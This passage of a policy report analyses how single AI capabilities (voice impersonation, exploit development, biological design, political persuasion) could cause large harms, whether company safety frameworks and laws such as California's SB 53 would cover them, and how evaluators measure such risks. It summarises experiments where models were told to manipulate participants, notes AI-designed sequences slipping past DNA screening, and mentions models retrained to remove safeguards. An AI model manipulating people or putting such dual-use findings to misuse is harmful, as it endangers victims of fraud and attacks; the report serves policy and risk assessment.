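The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already tried several other AI tools.

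If earlier models could already find plenty of flaws, attackers were probably limited more by exploit development, which is where Mythos Preview improved most clearly.

The model can also carry out more of an attack by itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. But the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, the technology journalist Tom Quinn reports. People might have to supply little more than a target and an instruction to attack a poorly defended network, but they would probably have to do much more against a well-defended one.

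None of this shows what a narrow hacking system could do, because Mythos Preview is outstanding at hacking but also has many other capabilities and a good deal of agency. Anthropic attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity to a broader ability to understand and modify complex software. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes it as a general-purpose language model.

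### What one self-spreading attack did without AI

The largest payment frauds are small compared with the worst cyberattacks. On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya through an altered update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. It copied itself between computers without further instructions and soon reached multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and put its loss at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion, roughly 90 times what Fideuram sent to the fraudsters.

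The hackers relied partly on an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and another group had leaked. With an AI that develops exploits, people could get such a tool without waiting for a leak. They would still need a way into their targets' networks, which the Russian hackers got by breaking into the accounting company's update system.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom didn't restore the files. Companies could rebuild their computers from backups, but they couldn't recover the business they had lost in the meantime.

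Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw more than three months before the attack. Many computers still lacked it, and NotPetya could also reach patched machines using passwords it had collected from other machines. An AI that finds flaws for defenders therefore helps only to the extent that they install the patches. Epoch AI concludes that if models like Mythos became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people, though this figure counts the people who depend on the software and doesn't measure how much they would lose.

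### Narrow systems for biological design

Biology has the clearest examples of powerful narrow systems. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues use the term "biological tools" for narrow but highly capable AI systems trained on biological data. Scientists use these tools, for example, to design proteins or predict the effects of mutations.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading AI biological tools by their potential for misuse. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they put 13 in the "Red" category of high concern. Several of these have capabilities such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape people's immunity. Another 15 tools were "Amber", meaning they need individual assessment. The ratings aren't evidence that anyone has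 misused the tools.

In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, published in *Science*, King, Driscoll and colleagues describe using AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Pappas writes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that these viruses were more than 90% similar to existing ones and dangerous only to the bacterium *E. coli*. Viruses of this kind could help treat infections that resist antibiotics. The model's developers had left viruses that could infect plants or animals out of its training data, but the precautions were largely voluntary, and the model is freely available.

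The model supplied the designs, while the researchers chose a natural virus as a template, made the new viruses and tested them. Anyone misusing a design would also have to turn it into a physical organism, usually by ordering DNA from a supplier. Many suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. Pappas reports that Microsoft discovered in 2025 that AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins could get past this screening, and that software patches followed to reduce the weakness. Better design can therefore defeat this check, much as a better voice clone defeats voice recognition.

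A designed virus could do harm on a much larger scale than any fraud. The 1918 influenza pandemic, caused by a natural virus, killed around 50 million people. Deaths are irreversible, and vaccines take time. The first Covid vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, held an exercise about a fictional AI-assisted pandemic and judged the scenario plausible. That judgment is expert opinion and doesn't show how likely such a pandemic is.

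### Whether laboratory work still protects against misuse

The usual reply is that biology requires practical skill that nobody can get from a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the best test of this so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet.

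Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The AI group did get further on average, and it had more completions than the other group on 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

AI helps much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and some experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group.

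Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a cause other than limited laboratory skill for this contrast when they re-examined one task from the trial by Hong and colleagues. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method, so the success rate for the practical work could have been as high as 41%.

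Many of the others had failed because the AI gave them wrong advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The real gain might be smaller, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so current AI could probably help more than the AI in the trial did.

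A lack of practical skill may also be less of an obstacle than people assume. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Automation could further reduce the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and operate the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its chemicals and deal with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations didn't involve living cells or animals.

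Newer uplift tests haven't settled the question. In the test described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), novices used AI to write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, another AI model, so the test measures how much more Beam helps than Kimi K3, not how much it would help compared with no AI. Reflection has begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

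General-purpose AI may also make narrow tools more dangerous. A biological tool is of little use to somebody who can't install it or interpret its output. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding agents can operate such tools for novices and help experts test far more designs. In that case, the harm would depend on both the narrow system and the general one.

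### Political persuasion

Persuasion is closer to impersonation, because both work by changing what somebody believes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. On average, a persuasive conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the AI's side relative to a control group. The most persuasive combination of methods moved them 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

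The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, so more computing power alone seems unlikely to make a model irresistible. The most persuasive models and methods also tended to produce less accurate claims.

These experiments had no human persuaders, so they couldn't show whether AI was superhuman. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) added that comparison. Its human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could prepare in advance and win cash prizes. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

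Altman's prediction of superhuman persuasion before superhuman general intelligence has therefore come true for text conversations between strangers. But the AI's advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with debaters given extra coaching. Its advantage may largely disappear on the telephone, where 294 words take about two minutes to say.

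The 2026 results are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI persuasion, but they don't refute those doubts, which were about getting people to act against their own interest. In one experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. The money was real, but the amount was too small to show much about whether AI could persuade someone to give up their savings.

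The effects also faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The conversations could still change the result of an election held the next day, and that result would stand even if opinions later drifted back.

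The effect on a whole country depends on how many people take part:

average change in opinion = share of people reached × average effect per person

If 2% of voters had a conversation that moved them by 10 points, average opinion would move by only 0.2 points. That could matter in a very close vote, although a point on an opinion scale isn't the same as a vote. Reaching 2% would also be difficult, since the conversations in the study typically lasted 14 minutes and the researchers paid people to have them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that security checks on messaging platforms may stop persuasive AI from reaching its targets.

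Opponents who know that a campaign is under way can respond quickly by using the same models to argue the other side. Labeling messages as AI-written doesn't seem to help, since earlier research found that it didn't make them less persuasive.

### What makes one capability outsized

| Capability | What people must still supply | How large one event can be | Whether the damage is reversible | How fast defenders can respond |
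|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live impersonation | A target, a pretext, accounts and money laundering | €95 million sent in the Fideuram case | Partly, if banks freeze the money in time | Minutes to call back, but years for every organisation to require it |
| Exploiting software flaws | A target, and probably skilled operators if it is well defended | About $10 billion for NotPetya, without AI | Partly, by rebuilding computers | Often months, until users install a patch |
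| Biological design | A laboratory, materials and practical work | Possibly millions of deaths, but no known case with AI | No | Months or longer for a new vaccine |
| Political persuasion | Access to people who are willing to talk | A close vote, but no measured case | Opinions mostly drift back, but decisions may stand | Immediately, if opponents notice the campaign |

Impersonation has a lower ceiling than software attacks or biological weapons mainly because its effects don't spread by themselves. To double the number of victims, a fraudster needs roughly twice as many successful deceptions. A self-spreading program or a contagious virus needs only one release. If each infected computer or person infects *R* others, the total after *n* rounds is

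1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ

When *R* is 2, the total passes two million after 20 rounds, but when *R* is 0.5, it never reaches 2. Defenders can therefore stop an outbreak without protecting everyone, but they have to lower *R* before many rounds have passed. That is much harder if a program spreads in minutes and companies take months to install a patch.

Someone who only wants to cause damage also doesn't have to get away with stolen money, which is the step that limits many frauds. They have nothing to launder, and there is no payment for a bank to recall.

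A single capability is therefore most dangerous when it removes the limiting step in causing harm that spreads on its own, is hard to reverse and outpaces defenders. Biological design best matches this kind of harm, but how much AI helps with the limiting step is still uncertain. There is stronger evidence that AI has improved a difficult step in software exploits, although the improvement came in a general-purpose model.

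Impersonation could easily cause more damage than biological design in most years, because far more people want to steal money than to start a pandemic, and a fraudster can try again the next day. It could still be much less dangerous than biological design in the worst year.

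## Would current capability thresholds and laws catch this kind of harm?

AI companies and lawmakers have written their safety rules mainly to limit the harm AI could do in the worst year. When a model passes a capability threshold or could do enough harm, its developer may have to test it, limit who can use it, protect it from theft or report its risks publicly. Impersonation fraud is already a crime, but this section counts a rule as catching it only if the risk of such fraud would require a developer to take at least one of these steps.

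GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' own rules as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Harms that the companies left out of their rules are therefore likely to be missing from the laws too.

### How large the harm must be

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". No known fraud comes close. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the €95 million sent in the Fideuram case would have had to be almost 2,000 times larger to qualify. Even Gallup's estimate for all scams against Americans in 2025, $68 billion, is about a third of that minimum. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

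OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category", with thresholds and required safeguards, only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, beyond what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

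OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework after finding that its Astra model might have reached a critical threshold in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still assesses the same three categories.

OpenAI also has a second set of rules with a much lower threshold, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's financial threshold is at least 200 times higher. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

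### Which kinds of deception the companies track

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category until April 2025. It said it removed the category because the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm and many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The company said it would keep studying how persuasive its models were, investigate misuse such as influence operations, and support standards that record where content came from. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the revised framework's clearer risk categories, while others objected to the changes.

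OpenAI's explanation for removing persuasion is mostly about politics and doesn't mention fraud, so the removal may have made less difference to impersonation than it seems. The framework still covers deception as part of "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". OpenAI studies this ability without setting a threshold, and the framework considers deception there only as a step towards some other severe harm.

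Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that manipulators could use to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" when the stakes are high, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) called the threshold "exploratory". Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, still lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk.

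Taken literally, Google DeepMind's definition could cover a call that persuades a bank's chairman to send €95 million. But the company's experiments measure how much a model itself changes people's attitudes and behaviour. They randomly assign people to a model explicitly told to steer them, a model without that instruction, or a comparison group without AI. A fraudster using live voice conversion does the persuading, so the voice model could make a theft possible even if it had no manipulative ability.

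It is also unclear how Google DeepMind would decide a borderline case. The independent analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but notes that it still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, is built around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks when it announced version 3.0, which concentrated on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. In a note to the October 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said the capability wasn't yet understood well enough to include. Anthropic's usage policy forbids fraud,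 but it applies to customers and doesn't set a capability threshold.

Meta is the only one of the four companies that treats large-scale fraud as a possible catastrophe. Cyber 3, one of the outcomes in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss to individuals or organizations" through fraud, extortion and scams. It has been in the document since the first version. The scenario includes impersonation, phishing and "pig butchering", another name for romance-baiting. AI must make the scams possible for much less money or time than they would otherwise take, so Meta is partly testing for marginal harm. If a model could contribute substantially to such a scenario, Meta will release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk.

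Meta's example abilities are running tens of thousands of realistic accounts on social media and financial services, and moving money through chains of accounts while evading money-laundering controls. These have little to do with sounding like a particular person. Florêncio and Herley's work on money mules suggests that the second ability could matter more than a better voice.

Meta has no fixed pass mark for fraud. In cybersecurity, a model that solves at least 75% of the simple exercises in any category, with ten attempts at each, must take harder tests before Meta can decide how risky it is. For fraud, Meta plans to ask experts what currently limits scammers most and then design a test for each obstacle that AI might remove.

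Cyber 3 does not fit well with Meta's own criteria, under which a catastrophe must be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. Meta leaves harms that "unfold gradually or be partially remediable" to its other safety processes, and that seems to describe a year of scams. OpenAI's criteria are very similar, partly because it drew on Meta's, yet OpenAI tracks neither persuasion nor fraud. One reason may be that OpenAI defines severe harm with a figure, while Meta never specifies how much money counts as a significant loss.

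### A single incident with nobody in charge

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Act doesn't ban any capability. Even when a risk clearly fits the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, developers must assess and disclose it but the Act doesn't require them to compensate victims.

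A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 if a frontier model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
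- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under the Act, theft includes theft by false pretense, which means obtaining someone's property by lying to them, so California's lawmakers evidently considered AI systems that defraud people. But they covered only systems that do so without real supervision, and in the frauds described earlier, people chose the victims, forged the papers and decided when to call.

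The condition about weapons has no such limit, so a model that helps a human expert make a biological weapon can pose a catastrophic risk under the Act, while one that helps a human thief can't, however much is stolen. The Bybit theft of $1.5 billion was large enough to qualify and was arguably a single incident. Even if the hackers had used AI for every deception, the theft and cyberattack clause would not have covered the theft, because people directed it.

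The Act doesn't define meaningful oversight. If a criminal starts 10,000 automated calls and reads a summary of the results each evening, a court could reasonably decide either way. The Act also doesn't define what counts as a single incident. A prosecutor might argue that one automated campaign against thousands of people was a single incident, but the phrase more naturally describes one event.

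OpenAI places conduct equivalent to theft under "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down a model. A developer that reads the law this way would probably focus more on models that steal on their own than on models that help people steal.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required at least $1 billion in damage but didn't require it to come from a single incident. A long series of scams could have counted, but only if the AI acted with no meaningful human intervention. Before signing the bill that December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature to replace much of the text with language modelled on California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, but neither deadline applies to a fraud that the definitions exclude.

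### Europe's broader definition of manipulation

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which names harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always consider. The code describes this as distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". It specifically mentions conversations over several turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

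This is the closest that any of these laws comes to describing live impersonation. The chairman of a bank is a high-stakes decision-maker, and the victims of automated scams could be a large population. The code sets no minimum loss, doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, and applies even if a person is directing the model. However, a systemic risk must have a significant effect on the European market or on public health, safety, rights or society as a whole, so one theft of €95 million probably wouldn't qualify.

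Developers also have some freedom to interpret the code. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation mainly as influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion. It has three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides a template for complying with the code in which developers identify a risk, analyse it and then determine whether it is acceptable. Outsiders will find that last step harder to check if the developer hasn't said what level of manipulation would be unacceptable.

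OpenAI's reason is that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. This is plausible for scams that begin as friendly conversation, but a company can monitor only its own services, not a free model running on a criminal's laptop.

### Compute thresholds and voice models

Most of these laws apply only to models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. California's threshold is 10²⁶, and New York's will be the same. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

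Lawmakers like compute thresholds because developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and because models trained with more compute are usually more capable overall. Training compute is much less useful for judging a single skill, because a model can learn to copy a voice with far less of it than it would need to learn to write code, answer legal questions and solve physics problems.

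For the type of AI model behind most current chatbots, a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A voice-cloning model of this type could have 500 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and train once on half a million hours of speech. If its developers divided each second of speech into 25 pieces, called tokens, the training data would contain 45 billion tokens, and training would take about 1.35 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about 1/74,000 of the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and 1/740,000 of the Californian threshold of 10²⁶. A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second could train the model in about four days, but would need nearly 8,000 years to reach the Californian threshold.

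The United States briefly had a reporting rule that accounted for dangerous narrow models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. ESM3, a protein model announced in 2024, used about 10²⁴ operations, which exceeded the biological threshold but not the general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

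A similar exception for speech, set at 10²³, would miss the voice model in the example, which is about 740 times below that level. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁰ would include it, but also many harmless research models. A criminal who needs to copy only one person's voice can adapt an existing model with very little extra computation.

The European rules for general-purpose AI probably wouldn't cover even an enormous voice model. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines treat more than 10²³ training operations as a sign that a model may be general-purpose if it generates text, speech, images or video. But in one of their examples, a model exceeds that figure and still doesn't qualify because it only transcribes speech. The Commission can designate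 a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, but only if it is general-purpose. California's definition of a frontier model similarly includes only models designed for "generality of output".

Other parts of the AI Act have no compute threshold. They prohibit certain uses of purposely deceptive AI that cause significant harm, and they require companies whose systems generate synthetic speech to mark it in a form that software can detect. If the mark survived the telephone line, it could help a bank recognise a cloned voice made with a commercial service. However, users of free models can switch the marking off.

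### Three test cases

Applying the rules to three cases shows which condition excludes each one. In the first, criminals use a standalone voice-cloning model to take €95 million from a bank. In the second, scam groups steal tens of billions of dollars in a year through many separate frauds, using general-purpose models to talk to victims while staff supervise. In the third, hackers use a cloned voice to get a password from a help desk, then break into the company's network themselves and cause an outage that costs just over $1 billion.

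| Rule | €95 million bank fraud | Tens of billions in scams over a year | Billion-dollar outage after a false call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No: size | No: size | No: size, model type |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold | Probably not: model type | Possibly | Probably not: model type |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Probably not: size | Probably not: aimed at other risks | Probably not: model type |
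| Meta's fraud outcome (Cyber 3) | Probably not: size, model type | Probably | Probably not: model type |
| California's SB 53 | No: size, human direction, model type | Probably not: single incident, human direction | No: human direction, model type |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No: size, human direction, model type | Probably not: single incident, human direction | No: human direction, model type |
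| EU code of practice | No: model type | Probably, for the largest models | No: model type |

The loss threshold in the American laws would be the hardest condition for the bank fraud to meet. If an autonomous frontier model had chosen the bank, forged the documents and made the calls, the theft would meet California's conditions on model type and human direction, but the loss would still be only about a ninth of the required $1 billion.

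The year of scams does far more damage, but each fraud counts separately under California's single-incident test. If AI agents stole the same money without supervision, their conduct would fit the Act's description of theft by false pretense, and only the single-incident test would keep the harm outside the Act. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no such test, but losses of tens of billions of dollars fall below its threshold.

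In the third case, the result depends on how much of the attack one model carries out. A frontier model that made the call, moved through the network and shut down the company's systems without supervision would probably meet California's definition, but lawyers might dispute the amount of damage, because the Act counts property damage or loss and much of the cost of an outage is lost sales. The real attacks on MGM and Marks & Spencer would have been too small to qualify.

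The table is a little unfair to the company frameworks, which are used to assess what a model could do before its release, not the cost of one later event. OpenAI would rate a model "High" in cybersecurity if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or otherwise remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model that could reliably deceive help desks might meet the second criterion if getting into company networks were a bottleneck for hackers. Meta lists convincing, personalised phishing on a massive scale among the abilities that could enable a major cyberattack. But a separate voice model used by human hackers would escape both companies' tests unless one of them had developed it and chosen to assess it.

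### The case for the present design

Most of these exclusions are deliberate. The strictest thresholds trigger drastic measures that make sense only for extreme dangers. If a model becomes Critical in one of OpenAI's tracked categories, the framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold. Stopping a general-purpose model's development because it had become good at imitating voices would be out of proportion to the fraud losses seen so far. It would also do little good while criminals could download other voice models for free.

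The other argument is that fraud already has its own laws and defences. Under US federal law, wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, or 30 if it affects a financial institution, whether the criminal uses a cloned voice or a plain email. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on automated calls with artificial voices also apply to AI-generated voices. The harm from fraud is also often reversible, unlike deaths in a pandemic, because banks can freeze or refund stolen money.

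The evidence on defences also supports OpenAI's view that persuasion needs solutions outside the model. Calling the person back on a known number works against any synthetic voice, even one made with a model whose developer has never published a safety framework. And companies can restrict a voice model without a formal threshold, as OpenAI did when it withheld Voice Engine from the public.

But police mostly enforce ordinary fraud law after the money has gone, and only if they can identify and reach the criminals. Britain's refund rule excludes large companies, and the United States has no equivalent. Withholding a model is voluntary, and a competitor may release a similar one the next month.

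Existing law can sometimes reach the people who supply the tools. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, passed largely to protect musicians, creates liability for distributing software whose primary purpose is to reproduce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. It has no compute threshold, so it can apply to small models as well as large ones. The primary-purpose test weakens it, because most cloning services have legitimate uses, such as dubbing films or restoring the voice of someone who has lost theirs, and could probably avoid liability even if some of their customers were thieves.

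The defence of the present design is most convincing for the €95 million theft, which banks and the police are better placed to prevent than an AI developer. It is less convincing for the year of scams, because tens of billions of dollars in losses across millions of households would be a national problem, and Meta has shown that a developer can include such losses in a safety framework. The outage is harder for either system to handle. Payment refund rules wouldn't help a company that lost its computers, or the customers who depended on it, and the AI laws wouldn't cover the call that let the attackers in.

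## How could evaluators measure the danger of a single capability?

A rule covering impersonation fraud would require evidence of how much harm a particular system could add. Evaluators can get this evidence in four main ways, but none measures the added harm directly.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | How well does the system do its own task, such as copying a voice? | Whether doing that task better leads to more thefts |
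| Uplift trial | Do people with the system deceive others more often than people without it? | The number of attempts, the size of payments and what happens to the money |
| Whole-chain exercise | Can an attacker complete every step? | How many criminals would try, and how often they would succeed |
| Monitoring | How much do criminals steal, and which tools do they use? | What they would have stolen without AI |

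### Component tests

The experiments in which listeners tried to spot cloned voices were component tests. Such tests are fairly cheap, and a developer can repeat them before each release. But a system can do very well on single skills and still fail to carry out the whole crime.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives an example from cybersecurity. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard exercises, most of which tested one difficult step of an attack, while earlier Gemini models had solved six. Google then tried it on 13 new exercises that each simulated an entire attack, and it completed none. Other models have since completed whole simulated attacks, so the high score on single skills was a useful early warning. Google treats it as one, setting "alert thresholds" below its capability thresholds to flag models that might reach the higher level before the next assessment.

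Some component tests measure willingness rather than skill. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* counts how often models try to argue for harmful positions when asked, so a model could try every time and still persuade nobody.

### Uplift trials

Google DeepMind has run the largest published trials of manipulation by AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

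In the finance experiments, participants thought they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote one of the funds. Others talked to a version that was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency. A comparison group read cards that favoured one fund. Everyone then divided the money again and decided whether to invest a small bonus, worth £1 in Britain, in the strategy they had chosen.

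| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: moved strongly towards a fund they already leaned to | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested some of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: donated some of the bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: moved strongly towards a supplement they already leaned to | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: gave up some of the bonus for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

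The researchers compared groups by odds ratio, which is one group's odds of an outcome divided by another's. The odds are the share of people with that outcome divided by the share without it. For the AI told to manipulate, the ratio was 4.76 for strengthening people's preference for a fund but only 1.52 for investing the bonus. The differences in donations and supplement purchases could have been due to chance. A test that measured only opinions would therefore have given a much more alarming result than one that measured what people did with money.

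Counting manipulative messages would also have been misleading. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions had almost the same effect on donations. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, although this was only a correlation. Indian participants also differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a trial in one country may not predict results in another.

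These trials provide less evidence about fraud than the word "manipulation" suggests, because the comparison group read cards instead of talking to a skilled human fraudster, and the conversations were in text. An uplift trial for live impersonation would need the same callers to use the same script, with a cloned voice in half the calls and an ordinary voice in the others. NCC Group's tests on its clients came close to this but had no comparison group.

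Google based its decision about Gemini 3 Pro on an earlier British trial with 610 participants. The model was more persuasive than the cards on most measures but not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google concluded that it had not reached the threshold for harmful manipulation. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro can't show whether both models were already dangerous. Google still assesses this risk and covers it in a section of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

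### Exercises covering the whole attack chain

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested whether language models give useful help at each stage of a fraud. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and checked the scenarios with law enforcement and policy experts. At each stage they gave each model two fixed prompts. Another language model graded the answers from 1, for a refusal, to 6, for a tool that could do the job with almost no human direction.

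Of the 20,088 tests, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 for usable material, and 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning that a criminal could use the answer immediately. The share scoring 4 or more was 22.5% for two freely available models retrained to remove their safeguards. One of these, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, had the highest average score of all the models when the prompts sounded innocent. Newer and larger models didn't consistently score higher.

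A model may therefore score low in this exercise because it refused to help, even if it was able to. The score is useful for judging a commercial service, but much less useful for judging a free model whose safeguards a user can remove. Mai and colleagues also tried only simple ways of getting around safeguards, so a determined criminal might get more help.

The exercise covered the whole chain, but nobody tried to deceive a victim with the answers. It also had no comparison group using ordinary web searches, so experts had to judge what a search would have found. It left out voice cloning, and the AI Security Institute cautions that AI-generated images, audio and video may help criminals to a different degree.

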